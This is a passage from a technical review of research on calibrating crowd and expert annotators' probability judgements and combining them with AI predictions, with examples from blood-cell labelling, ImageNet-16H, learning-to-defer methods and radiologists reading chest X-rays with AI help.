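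That difference affects which corrections work. Trueblood describes a method that pools a person's answers about cells that a neural network considers similar. It raised students' accuracy by up to six points. When half of the cells were blasts, it lowered professionals' accuracy from 90% to between 84% and 86%, and when 90% were blasts, it raised their accuracy by only a point. Trueblood suggests that students make more random errors, which pooling cancels out, whereas professionals' errors are systematic. Testing the method only on students would therefore not reveal that it can make experts' labels worse.

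### A contest with known answers

DiagnosUs is an app on which people compete to label medical images. It belongs to Centaur Labs, where two of the field experiment's researchers work. The app mixes known-answer items in with the unlabelled images. Users learn from feedback on the known-answer items only, and their scores on these items decide their place on the leaderboard and therefore their pay.

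Epping and colleagues recruited 290 users and randomly divided them into four groups. A third of the cells had known answers. The groups differed in whether blasts made up 20% or 50% of these known-answer cells, and in whether users gave yes/no answers or probabilities on a slider. Blasts made up 20% of the unlabelled cells in every group. The researchers got down to 20% by showing each normal cell in four orientations. Users had to judge at least 200 cells to qualify for a prize, and prizes ranged from $30 for first place to $1 for eighth to twelfth place. Users who gave probabilities competed on a quadratic score, which is a proper scoring rule. The others competed on accuracy, so a missed blast counted the same as a false alarm.

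The mix of known-answer items matters because people who aren't told that blasts are rare learn it from feedback. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) tested this in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* with 25 novices and 21 medical professionals, mostly medical technologists. Each person judged 360 cells with feedback and 360 without. Half of the first 120 cells in each set were blasts, and then the share dropped to 20% without warning. With feedback, both groups became more reluctant to say "blast" after the drop, though the professionals changed less than the novices. Neither group changed detectably without feedback.

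There was also reason to expect probabilities to make better labels than yes/no answers. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2023), in *Crowdsourcing a labeled dataset using binary choices versus probability judgments*, had 400 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judge 100 cells each. Half the workers gave yes/no answers and half gave probabilities. Individuals in both groups were right 66.3% of the time, but the majority yes/no answer was right for 82.9% of the cells, while the average probability fell on the right side of 50% for 88.2%. Averaging gives confident people more influence. If three people give a cell a 45%, 40% and 95% chance of being a blast, two of them would vote "no" and the majority would call it normal, but the average probability is 60%.

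### Correcting answers in log-odds

Averaging doesn't remove over-extremity that everyone shares. For that, Epping and colleagues used a standard recalibration formula with two numbers to fit:

logit(corrected) = α · logit(stated) + β

The logit of a probability p is the natural logarithm of its odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). It is zero at 50%, positive above that and negative below. An α below 1 pulls every answer towards 50%, which corrects answers that are too extreme, and an α above 1 pushes answers away from 50%. A positive β raises all the probabilities and a negative β lowers them.

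The novices in *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, an experiment that used these cells to teach calibration, began with an α of about 0.28 and a β close to zero. Take a novice who says 95%, and set β to exactly zero:

1. The odds are 0.95 / 0.05 = 19, and ln 19 = 2.94.
2. Multiplying by α gives 0.28 × 2.94 = 0.82.
3. Turning this back into odds gives e^0.82 ≈ 2.28, and 2.28 / 3.28 ≈ 70%.

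The same correction turns 60% into 53% and 99% into 78%. It can't handle 0% or 100%, whose log-odds are infinite, so a designer has to replace them with something slightly less extreme. Replacing 100% with 99% gives a corrected value of 78%, while replacing it with 99.9% gives 87%. This arbitrary choice would be one of the most important in the whole procedure if the annotators were like those who described the birds, whose most common answers were 0 and 100.

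Correcting people separately can improve a crowd's ranking of the cells, even though recalibration can't add to one person's resolution. If one annotator says 95% whenever she leans towards an answer and another says it only when she is nearly always right, separate corrections will temper the first annotator's answers more, so she will have less influence on the average.

### What the annotators missed

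Epping and colleagues fitted α and β to each person's answers on the known-answer items and used them to correct that person's other answers. They then averaged nine people's corrected answers for each cell. Next, they fitted a new α and β to these averages, again using the known-answer items. The table gives the results for the unlabelled cells when 20% of the known-answer items were blasts. An answer or label above 50% counts as "blast".

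| Type of answer | Misses, one person | False alarms, one person | Misses, crowd of nine | False alarms, crowd of nine | Expected calibration error, crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 35–40% | 10–15% | 28% | below 3% | intermediate |
| Probability as stated | 35–40% | 10–15% | between 9% and 28% | below 3% | intermediate |
| Corrected per person | 58% | about 3% | about 55% | below 3% | highest |
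| Corrected per person, then for the crowd | – | – | about 9% | about 3% | lowest |

When half of the known-answer items were blasts, people missed fewer of the unlabelled blasts and raised more false alarms, which brought the two error rates much closer together. This happened with every type of answer, for individuals and for crowds. Correcting each person's answers barely changed individual error rates in this condition. Crowd labels with both corrections again had the lowest calibration error, and those with only the individual correction had the highest.

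The correction reduced the total number of errors, although the 58% miss rate looks like a failure and Epping and colleagues warn that individual correction can go too far when blasts are rare. Suppose 20 of 100 cells are blasts. Before the correction, a typical person missed seven or eight blasts and raised eight to twelve false alarms, so 15 to 20 answers were wrong. Afterwards, the same person missed about twelve blasts and raised two or three false alarms, for a total of about 14 errors. This is roughly what the correction should do if the dividing line for calling a cell a blast is 50%. If misses are worse than false alarms, it is better to lower that line and leave the probabilities alone.

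The crowd has a different problem, which is that an average of calibrated answers need not be calibrated. When the individually corrected answers averaged between 29% and 43%, about 75% of the cells were blasts. Suppose three people look at a cell independently, and each gives a calibrated answer of 35%. Since only 20% of cells are blasts, each person has seen evidence that slightly more than doubles the odds that this one is. Together, their evidence multiplies the odds by about ten, from 0.25 to 2.5, which makes the probability 71%. But the average of their answers is still 35%, so the cell is labeled "normal".

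Real annotators look at the same picture and share some of their errors, so nine of them provide less information than nine independent annotators would. How much less is hard to know in advance, so the procedure estimates it from the known-answer items, using the crowd's own α and β. With only the individual correction, misses stayed at around 55% regardless of crowd size, but they fell steadily as the crowd grew once the crowd correction was added. At nine people, the combined procedure made about four errors per 100 cells, while the yes/no crowds missed nearly six blasts per 100 cells, not counting false alarms.

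The researchers then trained image-recognition networks on each set of labels and tested them on cells not used in training. The networks largely reproduced their annotators' errors. Those trained on yes/no labels from the 20% condition missed 24% of blasts, slightly fewer than the 28% missed in the labels. In the same condition, networks trained on stated probabilities missed significantly fewer, and those trained on labels with both corrections missed the fewest. With 50% blasts among the known-answer items, the networks' misses and false alarms were also much more balanced.

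The networks ranked in the same order as their labels, with the lowest calibration error after both corrections and the highest after the individual correction alone. But every type of network was worse calibrated than the labels it was trained on, so the model's own probabilities still need checking even when the labels are good. *Harnessing Human Uncertainty to Train More Accurate and Aligned AI Systems*, which used other DiagnosUs data, found that training on corrected soft labels made networks more accurate and brought them closer to experts' judgements. It also found a trade-off between calibrating a network and matching human uncertainty. This makes sense, because a network that is right more often than people are should also give its answers higher probabilities than they do.

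### How many known answers a correction needs

A DiagnosUs user who judged the minimum of 200 cells answered about 67 known-answer items. If 20% of these were blasts, only about 13 items would show how the user responds to blasts. Even under favourable assumptions, so few cases leave β uncertain by about ±0.6, which means a stated 50% could become anything from 35% to 65%. Researchers often need 100 or more judgements to estimate one person's miscalibration. Getting 100 known-answer judgements would mean showing each user about 300 cells, and only about 20 of the 100 would be blasts.

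Detecting miscalibration takes less data than correcting it. *BRcal* (2024), which describes software for fitting the same kind of correction, cites earlier results in which a statistical check of calibration behaved sensibly with as few as 30 cases. In the simulations in *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023), miscalibration became easier to detect as the number of cases grew. Thirty known-answer items might therefore be enough to flag an annotator whose probabilities are far off, but I would not expect them to give a reliable estimate of α.

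The crowd correction needs enough cells with known answers, but it does not need many answers from any one person. Epping and colleagues used 232 distinct cells, half of them blasts. Nine answers per cell would come to about 2,100 answers, or about 67 from each of 32 people. This set was large enough, but the researchers did not try smaller ones, so fewer cells might also work.

*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* estimated everyone's α and β together and pulled each person's values towards the group's, a technique called partial pooling. A platform could also use this technique to give newcomers roughly the group's correction and let each person's own record count for more as it grows.

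### When a correction stops holding

A change in the proportion of blasts is the easiest problem to work out on paper. Suppose a platform fits its correction on a set of cells that is 50% blasts, then applies it to a set that is 20% blasts. If annotators respond to blasts and to normal cells as before, the odds of a blast after any given answer fall to a quarter, so β should fall by ln 4, or 1.39. The novice's 95%, which was corrected to 70% above, should now be corrected to 36%, because 0.82 − 1.39 = −0.57.

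The DiagnosUs groups with 50% blasts among their known-answer items had this mismatch, since the researchers fitted the correction at 50% and used it on cells with 20%. The crowd correction still gave the best-calibrated labels in that condition, perhaps because a crowd's corrected labels often lie near 0 or 100%, where the mismatch has little effect. For example, cutting the odds to a quarter turns 99% into 96%. The mismatch would distort one person's hesitant answers much more.

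But people do not always respond as before. If annotators learn that blasts have become rare, they may lower their own probabilities, and a platform that also lowers β by 1.39 will count the rarity twice. If they get no feedback, they may not adjust at all. They can also adjust to the wrong rate. In the experiment by Lyu and colleagues, the block with feedback ended with 20% blasts. People stayed reluctant to say "blast" in the next block, which had no feedback, even though half of the cells were blasts again.

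Such habits can last. Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, analysed the answers of DiagnosUs users who sorted skin lesions into melanomas and harmless moles, in blocks of 80 images. Users were more reluctant to say "melanoma" in the block after one with feedback and 20% melanomas, and more willing after one with feedback and 50%. The shift was just as large in the second half of the next block, and it showed no sign of fading as the time between blocks increased from minutes to days. Blocks without feedback had little or no effect on the next one. An annotator may therefore carry habits from one client's project to another's, and a correction fitted last week may be out of date if the annotator has since had feedback on a different mix of cases.

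A designer also can't count on the direction of the effect. *Hip fracture or not?* (Zhang, Hung and colleagues, 2023) reported a reversed prevalence effect among non-experts judging hip fractures. It seems safer to refit the correction on new items with known answers after any change in the work than to calculate the effect the change should have.

New images can make the correction less accurate even if the share of blasts stays the same. Known-answer items need an agreed answer, which excludes the most ambiguous cells. The three pathologists who supplied the reference standard for the Mechanical Turk experiment classified 840 images and all agreed on only 633. In the DiagnosUs experiment, the researchers randomly split one pool of expert-labelled cells, so the "unlabelled" cells were no harder than the known-answer items. A hospital's images would include cells that specialists disagree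 about. Given the hard-easy effect, annotators are probably more overconfident on those cells, so a correction learned from the clear ones would be too weak.

People may also learn how the platform scores them. A user who enters several contests could see the same known-answer items again and remember the feedback. She would then be more accurate on these items than on new cells, and the platform would give her confidence too much weight.

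The leaderboard also gives users an incentive to exaggerate their confidence. A quadratic score rewards honesty if people want the best average score, but here they want to finish in the top twelve. Suppose a user is 70% sure about each of 67 known-answer items and needs an average penalty below 0.16 to win a prize. If she reports 70% every time, she needs at least 56 right answers and has about a 0.8% chance of getting them. If she reports 80%, she needs only 54 and has about a 3.5% chance. Exaggerating makes her expected score slightly worse but more than quadruples her chance of a prize.

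Epping and colleagues did not test whether users behaved this way, though they mention that incentives, feedback and people's choice of contests may interact with prevalence. Steady exaggeration would do limited harm, because the fitted α would correct for it. Exaggeration that depends on the state of the contest would be worse, because near the end a user in thirteenth place has reason to gamble while the leader has reason to play safe, and a single α for the whole contest would fit neither well. The Mechanical Turk experiment avoided this problem by basing each worker's possible $5 bonus on one randomly chosen answer, scored with a proper scoring rule, so workers did not compete with each other.

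## Estimating a person's reliability from past answers instead of asking

A system can infer how far to trust a person's next answer from how often they have been right on cases with known answers. Because it never asks how confident they are, they have no chance to exaggerate. In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating observers' error rates. *Dynamic Bayesian Combination of Multiple Imperfect Classifiers* (2012) justifies a later version on the grounds that a realistic measure of people's confidence is rarely available. Newer methods combine a person's record with an AI model's probabilities.

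### How much three levels of confidence added

A system that doesn't ask people how confident they are loses whatever benefit that information would have brought. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) measured this benefit in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, using a dataset called ImageNet-16H. They took 1,200 photographs in 16 categories, such as bear, oven and bicycle, and distorted each one at four strengths. Each of 145 participants classified 200 of the resulting pictures and rated their confidence in each answer as low, medium or high. Five image-recognition networks classified the same pictures and gave a probability for every category.

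The researchers then combined one person's answer with one network's probabilities. Their statistical model learned from pictures with known answers how much weight to give each confidence rating, so they did not have to decide in advance what probability "high" stood for. The ratings only had to separate right answers from wrong ones. In some versions, the model also learned which categories people and networks tended to get wrong. The table shows how often the combined answer was right, averaged over the five networks.

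| Used besides the person's answer and the network's probabilities | Least distorted | Second level | Third level | Most distorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 92.5% | 89.5% | 83.0% | 70.7% |
| Person's confidence | 92.7% | 89.9% | 84.1% | 72.2% |
| Correction for typical errors | 92.8% | 90.2% | 84.4% | 73.8% |
| Both | 93.3% | 90.6% | 85.0% | 74.8% |

Once the system corrected for typical errors, confidence added between 0.4 and 1.0 percentage points. It added more, between 1.0 and 2.7 points, when the researchers withheld the network's probabilities and used only its answer. Steyvers and colleagues recommend asking for confidence as a simple way to improve such combinations. But learning from past errors helped at least as much in this table, and it required nothing extra from the participants. (Some of that gain came from correcting the networks' errors, not the people's.)

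Confidence may matter more in other tasks. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler formula to combine answers. On ImageNet-16H, ignoring confidence made no detectable difference to teams of people and networks. The paper also used answers from 171 neuroscience experts, who had each read three pairs of research summaries, picked the summary in each pair with the real results and marked their confidence on a slider. Three language models did the same task slightly better than the experts. Adding an expert improved every team of models when the formula used confidence, but not reliably when it ignored confidence.

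However, the second formula ignored the models' confidence as well as the experts', so the loss can't be attributed to the experts' confidence alone. If a person and a model disagree on a two-choice question and neither expresses any doubt, the system can only choose the answer from whichever is usually better, so a team of two can hardly beat its better member. The researchers also chose language models that were not much better than the experts, because a person can add little to a much better model.

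### Counting a person's answers

Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, left human confidence out altogether, on the grounds that people find it hard to assess and slow to give. Their method has three steps:

1. Correct the network's probabilities if they are too extreme, using a simpler relative of the log-odds correction for the blood-cell annotators.
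2. Count how often the person gives each answer for each true category. The resulting table is called a confusion matrix.
3. For a new picture, multiply the network's probability for each category by how often the person gives this answer when that category is the true one. Then divide by the total, so that the results add up to 100%.

The third step is Bayes' rule. Suppose the network gives category A 60% and category B 40%, and the person says B. Her record shows that she says B for 90% of the pictures that are B and for 20% of those that are A:

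P(B | she says B) = (0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.36 / 0.48 = 75%

Her answer replaces the network's, even though she never said how sure she was. If the network had given A a probability of 90%, the same calculation would give B only 33%, and the final answer would remain A.

On the least distorted ImageNet-16H pictures, people were wrong 10.0% of the time, one of the networks 11.1%, and the two combined 6.0%. On the most distorted pictures, the error rates were 39.8% for people, 22.1% for the network and 19.6% for the two combined.

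Kerrigan and colleagues report that ten pictures with known answers are enough to fit the method, even though a confusion matrix for 16 categories has 256 entries. They start by assuming that the person is right about as often as the network was on its training pictures, with mistakes spread evenly, and ten answers can change only a small part of that assumption. The result suggests that a rough guess about a person can be good enough, even when it depends little on their own answers.

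For each picture, the researchers drew one answer at random from those of several crowd workers, so the matrix describes an average worker rather than any particular person. A designer who wants to know how Dr Smith differs from Dr Jones needs enough answers from each.

### When the person and the model make the same mistakes

The formula treats the person's answer and the network's probabilities as independent given the true category. Among pictures that are really A, she must therefore be no more likely to say B when the network gives B a higher probability. The assumption fails if the same blur misleads both of them. Suppose she says B for 40% of the A pictures on which the network is unsure, instead of her usual 20%. The correct probability of B in the example is then 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.24) = 60%, so the system's 75% is too high.

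Kerrigan and colleagues checked this assumption with a measure that is zero under full independence. The measure was at most 0.04 for the small, undistorted CIFAR-10 photographs. On ImageNet-16H, it rose with distortion, from 0.12 to more than 0.3. On the most distorted pictures, the combination was still right more often than the network alone, but its probabilities were less trustworthy, with an expected calibration error of 0.085 even after fitting on about 5,000 pictures, compared with 0.073 for the network.

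Nalisnick and colleagues describe the problem as double-counting. If the person and the model look at the same picture, some of the information in the person's answer is already in the model's probabilities. They made a network's probabilities more or less extreme without changing its answers, and combined each version with people's answers from ImageNet-16H. The best-calibrated version never gave the best combination. It did when they combined a network that classified photographs of skin lesions with a simulated helper given only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location, as it should when the network and the helper use different information.

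The assumption also fails if the person sees the model's answer before giving her own. A designer who wants to use the formula should therefore collect her answer before showing her the model's. The formula then weighs the two answers for her, which is an advantage because people, such as radiologists, can lose accuracy by giving AI advice the wrong weight.

Another option is to estimate how strongly the answers are related. Kelly, Boyd and colleagues (2025) did this in *Bayesian Inference for Correlated Human Experts and Classifiers* to predict a panel's majority vote without asking every member. Their program starts from a network's probabilities, then queries experts one at a time, choosing whichever is likely to be most informative, until its estimated chance of getting the majority wrong is low enough. The researchers tested it on chest X-rays that five radiologists had already labelled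 normal or abnormal. It matched the majority every time with an average of 2.55 votes per X-ray, whereas waiting for three radiologists to agree would take at least three. For colon slides labelled by three pathologists, it needed an average of 1.58.

The program learned these relationships as it went, from sets of only 250 images. But it was predicting the panel's opinion, so if most of the radiologists missed the same lesion, a prediction that they would miss it counted as correct.

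### What a single answer hides

Even if the person and the model make unrelated mistakes, a confusion matrix treats all her B answers alike. Suppose half of the pictures are clear to her and half are murky. On clear pictures she says B for 98% of the Bs and 4% of the As. On murky ones she says B for 82% of the Bs and 36% of the As. Her averages are the same 90% and 20% as before. If the network gives 60/40 in both cases, her answer should have very different effects:

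| Picture | She says B when it is B | She says B when it is A | Probability of B after she says B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear to her | 98% | 4% | 94% |
| Murky to her | 82% | 36% | 60% |
| Average, as in her confusion matrix | 90% | 20% | 75% |

The 75% estimate is correct on average, but too low for the clear pictures and too high for the murky ones. She knew which kind she was looking at, but the system didn't use that knowledge.

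Nalisnick and colleagues prove that this loss is general. They assume a person whose own confidence is calibrated but who gives only an answer. If she can tell apart two kinds of cases that the model cannot, and might give the same answer for both, the combined probabilities will not be calibrated for each kind. In their simulations, the combination was perfectly calibrated within the groups of cases the model could tell apart, but within the groups the person could tell apart, it had a calibration error of 0.09 in one simulation and 0.14 in another.

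One remedy they mention is to collect several answers from the same person. This works if her answers vary in proportion to her doubt, so that she says B seven times in ten when she is 70% sure of B. But if she always picks the answer she thinks is more likely, asking again reveals no more about her doubt than a single click on a CIFAR-10 picture did.

It would be simpler to ask her whether she is sure. The system could then keep one confusion matrix for her "sure" answers and another for her "unsure" ones. If she used the words consistently, it would recover the 94% and the 60%. She would not have to be calibrated, because the system would use the counts to estimate how reliable each kind of answer is. However, each matrix would need its own supply of known answers.

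### Learning when to hand over a case

Combining the person's answers with the model's takes her time on every case. Learning to defer, a method that goes back to 2018 work by David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel, is meant to ask her only when she is more likely than the model to be right.

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) describes a common version of this method. The network has one output for each category and an extra one for handing the case to the person. Training raises the output for the true category, and also raises the extra output whenever the person classified that example correctly. In use, the system hands over a case if the extra output is the highest.

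A person who recognises 80% of As and 90% of Bs has a 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 84% chance of being right when the network gives A a 60% probability. That is higher than the network's 60%, so the system should hand the case to her. When the network gives A a 95% probability, her chance is only 80.5%, so the system should decide alone.

This method is difficult because the system must estimate an operator's chance of being right before she has looked at the case. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that handing over cases optimally requires estimates fine enough to identify exactly the cases where she does better than the system. The more specialised her skill, the finer the estimates must be, and a system that could make them might have little need for her.

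A doctor may also have information that the system lacks. Suppose a model is right on 80% of a group of scans that it cannot tell apart. The doctor is right on 95% of the scans from patients she has treated before, who make up a quarter of the group, and on 70% of the rest. Her average is about 76%, lower than the model's, so the system never hands these scans over to her. If it had a record of which patients she had treated, it could hand over only their scans, and almost 84% of the answers would be right. Nalisnick and colleagues suggest collecting the missing information only for cases where the decision to hand over is close. The doctor could supply some of it by saying how sure she is, but she would have to look at the scan first, so the system would not save her any time.

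A person's record can also go out of date. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. They also found that the accuracy of nine out of 2,571 CIFAR-10 annotators dropped by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of the session. This is weaker evidence, because so few annotators were affected and some such drops would happen by chance. Their remedy is to tell the system whether the person's most recent checked answers were right. This improved accuracy in simulations, but it works only if somebody checks answers quickly enough to detect a decline.

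### Profiling a doctor from a few answers

Filling a confusion matrix takes many answers, and doctors' answers are expensive. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveHAI*, tried to use only three to eight answers for each diagnosis. They trained a small network to turn a doctor's answer and features of the image into a probability for every diagnosis. The same answer can therefore count for more on one image than on another. The system then multiplies these probabilities by the diagnostic AI's, much as in the third step above.

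The method also selects which cases to show the doctor. Once the doctor has given two answers per diagnosis, the method repeatedly finds cases on which its current estimate of the doctor is neither very certain nor very uncertain, collects the doctor's answer on one for each diagnosis, and retrains the network.

Zhao and colleagues tested this on the existing answers of one ophthalmologist, who had graded eye disease in diabetics, and one pathologist, who had classified colon slides. They also used a third dataset, with simulated doctors. The table gives the share of correct diagnoses.

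| | Eye disease, five grades | Colon slides, three categories |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 51.8% | 64.7% |
| AI alone | 48.9% | 68.3% |
| Confusion matrix, 3 answers per diagnosis | 53.8% | 69.0% |
| ActiveHAI, 3 answers per diagnosis | 58.0% | 72.2% |
| Confusion matrix, 8 answers per diagnosis | 58.4% | 73.0% |
| ActiveHAI, 8 answers per diagnosis | 60.0% | 74.3% |
| Confusion matrix, all answers | 62.6% | 76.0% |
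| ActiveHAI, all answers | 62.4% | 77.1% |

The advantage over the confusion matrix is clearest with very few past answers and shrinks as they accumulate. Part of it may come from correcting the AI's mistakes rather than from estimating the doctor's reliability better, because the small network takes the image as input and learns from the correct diagnoses.

The researchers tested only one doctor per task, which is little evidence of how the method would do with other doctors. They also balanced the cases, with equal numbers of each grade or category, and left out one type of colon cancer because experts almost always recognise it. They chose not to ask doctors for their confidence because they consider rating every possible diagnosis too burdensome. But they did not compare their method with asking a simpler question, such as whether the doctor was sure of the one diagnosis she gave.

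### Asking compared with counting

| Method | What the person provides | Known answers needed | Doubt about the individual case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | An answer and a number | None to start, often 100 or more to correct one person | Kept, if the numbers separate right from wrong answers |
| Low, medium or high | An answer and a word | Enough to learn what each word is worth | Kept roughly |
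| Confusion matrix | An answer | Some for every category | Lost |
| Learning to defer | An answer on some cases | A training set that the person has also answered | Estimated from the case before the person sees it |
| ActiveHAI | An answer | Three to eight per diagnosis in the tests | Recovered only as far as the image explains it |

Asking for numbers can be slow, as it was with the CIFAR-10 pictures. Asking for a single word should take much less time. It is probably most worth the time when each case has only one expert and the system can check some of the answers later.

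Reliability estimated from past answers can also fail to transfer to new conditions. The students who judged blood cells missed a larger share of the cancerous ones when these were rare, so a confusion matrix from a balanced test would have overstated how many they would catch. In principle, the matrix should stay accurate when a disease becomes rarer, because it records answers separately for sick and healthy patients. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) acknowledges a similar limit, since its analysis assumes that experts behave the same way in use as in training.

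None of these studies tested its method with experts at work. Kelly and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues replayed labels that doctors had given earlier, and Yáñez and colleagues combined the neuroscientists' answers after they were collected. Mou and colleagues simulated their experts. In one test, *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) used pooled answers from CIFAR-10 crowd workers, with errors added, as its "experts". Meta uses a related method, described in *Efficient Model Performance Evaluation Using a Combination of Expert and Crowd-sourced Labels*, to measure its models' performance, not to decide individual cases.

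Replaying old answers cannot show how people would change once the system was running. A radiologist who received only the scans a model couldn't settle would see harder cases than before, and a different share of them might show disease. Her record on ordinary scans could make her look more reliable than she is on these harder ones.

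## Radiologists reading chest X-rays with and without AI

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, collected new judgments from 227 professional radiologists, who gave probabilities for findings on chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. The answers are public in the Collab-CXR dataset.

### A slider and a separate decision

The X-rays came from 324 past patients of Stanford University's healthcare system. Radiologists moved a slider to show how likely they thought each finding was. Labels divided the slider into six parts: "highly unlikely" (below 10%), "very unlikely" (10–30%), "unlikely" (30–50%), "possible" (50–70%), "likely" (70–90%) and "highly likely" (90% or more). The main results concern two broad findings, a cloudy area in the lungs and an abnormality of the heart or the space around it.

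Radiologists also said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up for each finding they had not ruled out, so they could give a low probability and still act cautiously. By comparing the probabilities with the recommendations, the researchers estimated that the median radiologist considered a false alarm about half as bad as a miss. A radiologist with those values should recommend treatment or follow-up whenever the probability is above a third.

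The AI was an image-recognition network trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays, and it gave a probability for each finding from the image alone. In some conditions the radiologists also saw the patient's clinical history (the treating doctor's note, vital signs and laboratory results). Before they started, the radiologists read how the AI had compared with radiologists in earlier research, looked at 50 X-rays with its predictions and passed a short comprehension test.

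With or without the AI, and with or without the history, there were four conditions. A radiologist who reads each patient only once can't show how the AI changed her mind about that patient, but one who reads a patient again may remember her first answer. The researchers therefore used three designs:

| Design | Radiologists | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| One reading | 159 | 60 patients each, 15 per condition, no patient twice |
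| Four readings | 33 | The same 60 patients in all four conditions, at least two weeks apart |
| Two readings | 35 | 50 patients each, first without the AI and then with it |

The two-week gap seems to have prevented carryover between sessions, since radiologists moved towards the predictions on their screen but not towards those they had seen in an earlier session. The two-reading design can't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of a second look at the X-ray.

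Many chest findings have no definitive test, and whether a patient gets further tests depends on what the radiologist reported. The researchers therefore asked five chest specialists at Mount Sinai, each with at least ten years' experience, to rate all 324 patients from the X-ray and the history. A finding counted as present if the specialists gave it an average probability above 50%.

### A better reader than most, but little help to them

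Given one patient with a finding and one without, the AI assigned the higher probability to the patient with the finding 85% of the time. It outperformed 78% of the radiologists on this measure, so its predictions could have helped most of them a lot. A formula that combined the AI's prediction with a radiologist's unaided probability reached 88%, so the radiologists' assessments contained some information that the AI's predictions lacked.

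Showing radiologists the AI's predictions did not improve their average performance. The researchers measured performance mainly by the absolute gap between the probability a radiologist stated and the panel's verdict, counted as 0 or 1. The gap averaged 0.226 without any help. The clinical history reduced it by 0.009, while the AI's predictions raised it by 0.003, well within the margin of error. The radiologists' probabilities moved 18% closer to the AI's predictions, so the radiologists had not ignored the AI. They also took about 4% longer.

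This average combines effects in opposite directions. When the AI was confident that a finding was absent, seeing its prediction brought radiologists closer to the panel. When its prediction was in the middle of the range, seeing it moved them further from the panel and led to more wrong follow-up decisions. The AI also helped radiologists who had been unsure on their own and hurt those who had been confident that the finding was absent.

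That last pattern may partly be regression to the mean. The researchers sorted answers by the radiologist's unaided probability and used the same answer as the baseline for measuring the AI's effect. A radiologist who says 2% today might say 8% for the same X-ray in two weeks, even without AI. If the finding is absent, as it usually is in such cases, the second answer is less accurate. An answer of 50% has more room to improve. The four-reading design includes two readings without AI, so researchers could use one to sort the patients and the other as the baseline. Sorting by the AI's prediction avoids the problem, so the harm from uncertain predictions is the firmer result.

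The absolute gap also favors exaggerated answers, as it did with the medical residents. The panel judged these findings present only about 15% of the time, so someone who always answered 0% would have had an average gap of 0.15, smaller than the radiologists' gap. The measure can also count an improvement as harm. Suppose a radiologist gives each patient in a group a 5% chance of having a finding that 20% of them have, then raises her estimate to 20% after seeing the AI's prediction. Her Brier score improves from 0.18 to 0.16, but her average gap grows from 0.23 to 0.32. The scoring of follow-up decisions has a similar flaw, since the researchers weighted false alarms and misses equally while the radiologists did not.

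Agarwal and colleagues estimated how well the radiologists could have done on the same measure if each had perfectly combined their unaided answers with the AI's predictions. Their answers would have been clearly closer to the panel's, including on cases where the AI made the radiologists worse. So the flaws of the measure can't fully explain the result.

Poor calibration doesn't explain it either, because the effects kept the same pattern when the researchers recalibrated the radiologists' probabilities. The pattern also held when they replaced each slider position with the midpoint of its labelled range, which suggests that six verbal labels would have been enough for this purpose. Recalibration reduced the average unaided gap from 0.226 to 0.187, a much larger reduction than the clinical history produced. That figure overstates the improvement, because the researchers fitted the correction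 on the same cases they scored, and set a radiologist's probabilities for a finding to zero if none of her patients had it.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose a finding has a 50% chance of being present before anyone looks at the X-ray. A radiologist and an AI each read the image and put the probability at 80%. If their evidence is independent, each reading multiplies the odds by four, so the odds become 16 to 1 and the probability is 94%. But if both rely on the same shadow, the AI's answer adds nothing and the probability is still 80%.

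The researchers tested whether radiologists allow for this overlap. They fitted a formula with two weights:

log-odds with AI = b × AI's evidence + d × log-odds without AI

The AI's evidence is the logarithm of the factor by which its prediction should change the odds. A perfect reasoner would give both terms a weight of 1 and calculate that factor after accounting for what she had already seen. The researchers compared a version of the formula that calculates the factor this way with one in which radiologists treat the AI's evidence as independent of their own. The independent version fitted the radiologists' answers much better, with weights of 0.26 on the AI's evidence (b) and 0.88 on their own judgement (d). The radiologists therefore seem to have given the AI too little weight compared with their own judgement and ignored the overlap between its evidence and theirs.

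The errors can partly cancel. With these weights, the radiologist in the example estimates 83%, close to the correct 80% if she and the AI rely on the same evidence. If their evidence is independent, the correct estimate is 94%, and hers is much too cautious. Advising her to trust the AI more would therefore improve her estimate when the evidence is independent but worsen it when the evidence is the same.

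Ignoring the overlap can also move the radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 15% of all patients have a finding, compared with 30% of those who receive a certain AI prediction, so the prediction alone is evidence for the finding. The radiologist has already seen a suspicious shadow and puts the probability at 50%. If the AI usually gives shadows like this one a higher number, its low prediction is a reason to doubt the finding. If a prediction this low is half as common among such shadows when the finding is present as when it is absent, she should lower her estimate to 33%, but the fitted formula raises it to 56%.

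The researchers saw this pattern. When the AI's predictions were between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their probabilities on average, whereas the perfect reasoner would have lowered them. The table sorts the radiologists' assessments by what someone who ignores the overlap would do. Negative numbers mean the AI brought the answer closer to the panel's.

| Effect of ignoring the overlap | Share of assessments | Observed change in the gap | Change for a perfect reasoner |
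|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, but not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
| Right direction, possibly too far | 52.4% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

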